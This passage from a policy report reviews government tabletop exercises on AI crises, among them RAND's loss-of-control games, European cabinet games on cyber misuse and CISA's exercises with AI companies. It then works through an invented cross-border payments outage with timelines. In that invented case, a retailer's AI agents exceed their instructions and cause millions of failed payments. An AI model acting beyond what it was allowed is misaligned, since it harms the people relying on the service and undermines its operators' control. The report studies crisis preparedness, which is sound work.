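These results show what the players said they wanted, and most of them had never held the jobs they were playing. Of the 50 players, 33 were analysts from RAND and other organisations, and only one of the four groups consisted entirely of current and former officials. RAND had also chosen to focus on loss of control. The organisers told the players in the second turn who was responsible, so the games can't show how long a real investigation would take or whether it would reach the right answer. The days of uncertainty after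 the attack on Hugging Face do support the players' worry about attribution.

The choice of scenario also affects what players ask for. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes another RAND game, in which the proposals included better surveillance for disease outbreaks. That would not have helped the players in the robot game. A government that bases its spending on one exercise may prepare only for that scenario.

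### Three European cabinets

Senior officials played three later games in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 officials in each country acting as cabinet members. RAND's European branch developed the games with Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues published the results in July 2026 in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*.

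In the scenario, criminals use FlowGPT, an invented AI model that the players' own government has funded, for a wave of cyberattacks. The cabinet can at least put pressure on the developer. In the second turn, a competitor releases an equally capable model with few safeguards and weights that anyone can download, so putting pressure on FlowGPT's developer is then of little use.

The players spent time debating whether they had a national crisis or an ordinary policing problem, because nobody had agreed in advance what would trigger a crisis response. They could not evaluate the model themselves, so they had to rely on the developer's account of its risks. Acting against the developer would have meant admitting that the government had backed a dangerous product. That conflict of interest could arise wherever a state invests in an AI company. A plan could deal with it by letting a minister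 who had no part in the investment decide whether to act.

One game per country is weak evidence, and a simulated cabinet can't show whether ministries would carry out its decisions. Still, these officials asked for much the same things as the American players, including independent technical staff and international arrangements that they could activate quickly.

Other governments have done less in public. Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, co-hosted a day-long exercise in spring 2025 with a think tank, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI). CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* describes the findings as preliminary. The G7's finance ministries have promised exercises on AI-driven cyberattacks but have not reported any results.

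### CISA's exercises with AI companies

CISA tested how companies and the government would work together, which RAND's games mostly did not. Its first AI exercise, on 13 June 2024, brought together more than 50 AI experts, according to Akin Gump's *CISA, JCDC, Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise* (2024). SC Media's *Initial AI cyber tabletop exercise spearheaded by CISA* reports that the exercise lasted four hours. The players worked through a cyber incident involving an AI system and discussed how to share information about it.

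At the second exercise, AI companies and operators of essential services tested a draft playbook. CISA had planned to use the lessons from both exercises in the final version, which it published in January 2025. The playbook contains checklists of what a company should report after an incident and explains what CISA will do with the information. Companies take part voluntarily.

The exercises had better follow-up than Cygnus or Crimson Contagion, because CISA turned the discussion into a document and tested a draft with the people who would use it. Their scope was narrower, though, since the published aims cover information sharing and companies' response plans but not settling disputes between departments.

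In *Thoughts*, a commentary on the exercise, Lucas praised CISA for running it and wanted more exercises. But he argued that "information sharing" is too broad a problem, and that organisers should ask which facts each party lacks and why the other might provide them. The Medicare breach supports his argument, because OpenAI's first email shared information but not enough of what officials needed. A more useful exercise would give one group of players the developer's logs and another the victim's, then measure how long they took to work out together what had happened.

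In November 2025, CNAS was still recommending regular exercises with AI companies and a formal way to learn from real incidents.

### A payments failure in two countries

The following case and its figures are invented. AI agents disrupt a company that processes card payments in two neighbouring countries, and a million payments an hour fail. The agents' developer is in a third country. The defence ministry in the processor's home country suspects a hostile state. That country's government has no legal power over the developer, so it has to ask the developer to stop the agents. Five departments must clear the request: finance, interior, digital affairs, foreign affairs and defence.

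Suppose each department needs four hours to clear the request. If they clear it in that order, it takes 20 hours. If they all clear it at the same time and then meet for two hours to settle their differences, it takes six. Suppose also that the developer needs six hours to stop the agents once it receives the request, and that its systems delete detailed records after 12 hours. Hour 0 is when the processor alerts the government.

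| Hour | Separate plans | Joint plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The finance ministry begins work on the request. The defence ministry starts its own inquiry. | The alert triggers the plan, and finance leads. A named official asks the developer to keep its records and calls the neighbouring government. All five departments receive the same draft. |
| 6 | Six million payments have failed. Finance has cleared the request, interior is halfway through, and the other three have not seen it. | Six million payments have failed. The departments end their meeting and send the request. They tell the public how to pay in the meantime, and blame nobody. |
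| 24 | 24 million payments have failed. The request went out at hour 20, and the agents are still running. The neighbour has limited cash withdrawals without warning. | The agents stopped at hour 12, after 12 million failed payments. Investigators from both countries are comparing the developer's records with the processor's. |
| 72 | The agents stopped at hour 26, after 26 million failed payments. The developer's records of the first eight hours no longer exist, so the defence ministry can neither prove its suspicion nor drop it. | The records show that a retailer's agents exceeded their instructions and that no state was involved. Ministers end the response, and finance takes charge of compensation. |

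The joint plan saves 14 hours and 14 million payments, although no department works faster. The early call about records is just as valuable. It needs no clearance during the crisis, because the departments approved it when they wrote the plan.

The six-hour figure is sensitive to delays in a single department, because joint clearance takes as long as the slowest one. If defence needed ten hours, the joint decision would take 12, which is still less than the 26 hours needed if departments cleared it one after another. If one objection forced all five departments to clear a second draft, the joint decision would take ten hours. An exercise with real officials could replace these guesses with measured times.

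The faster process also makes an unchecked claim more likely to get through, because all five departments read the draft at once and each can assume that another has checked it. Suppose the first draft had stated the defence ministry's suspicion as fact and included a public accusation against the hostile state. Ministers would have made the accusation at hour 6, three hours before investigators in the neighbouring country traced the agents to the retailer. In the slower process, the foreign ministry would have started its review at hour 12, after that discovery, and could have struck out the accusation.

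One remedy is to build on the RAND players' idea of no-regret steps, which make sense whoever is responsible. Keeping the records, stopping the agents and arranging other ways to pay all qualify, so they can go ahead at hour 6. An accusation would not restore payments and is hard to take back, so the plan could require a separate decision on it, no earlier than hour 24, after someone outside the defence ministry has checked the evidence. Ministers would face a harder choice if a hostile state were responsible and seemed about to strike again, because waiting until hour 24 might give it time to do so.
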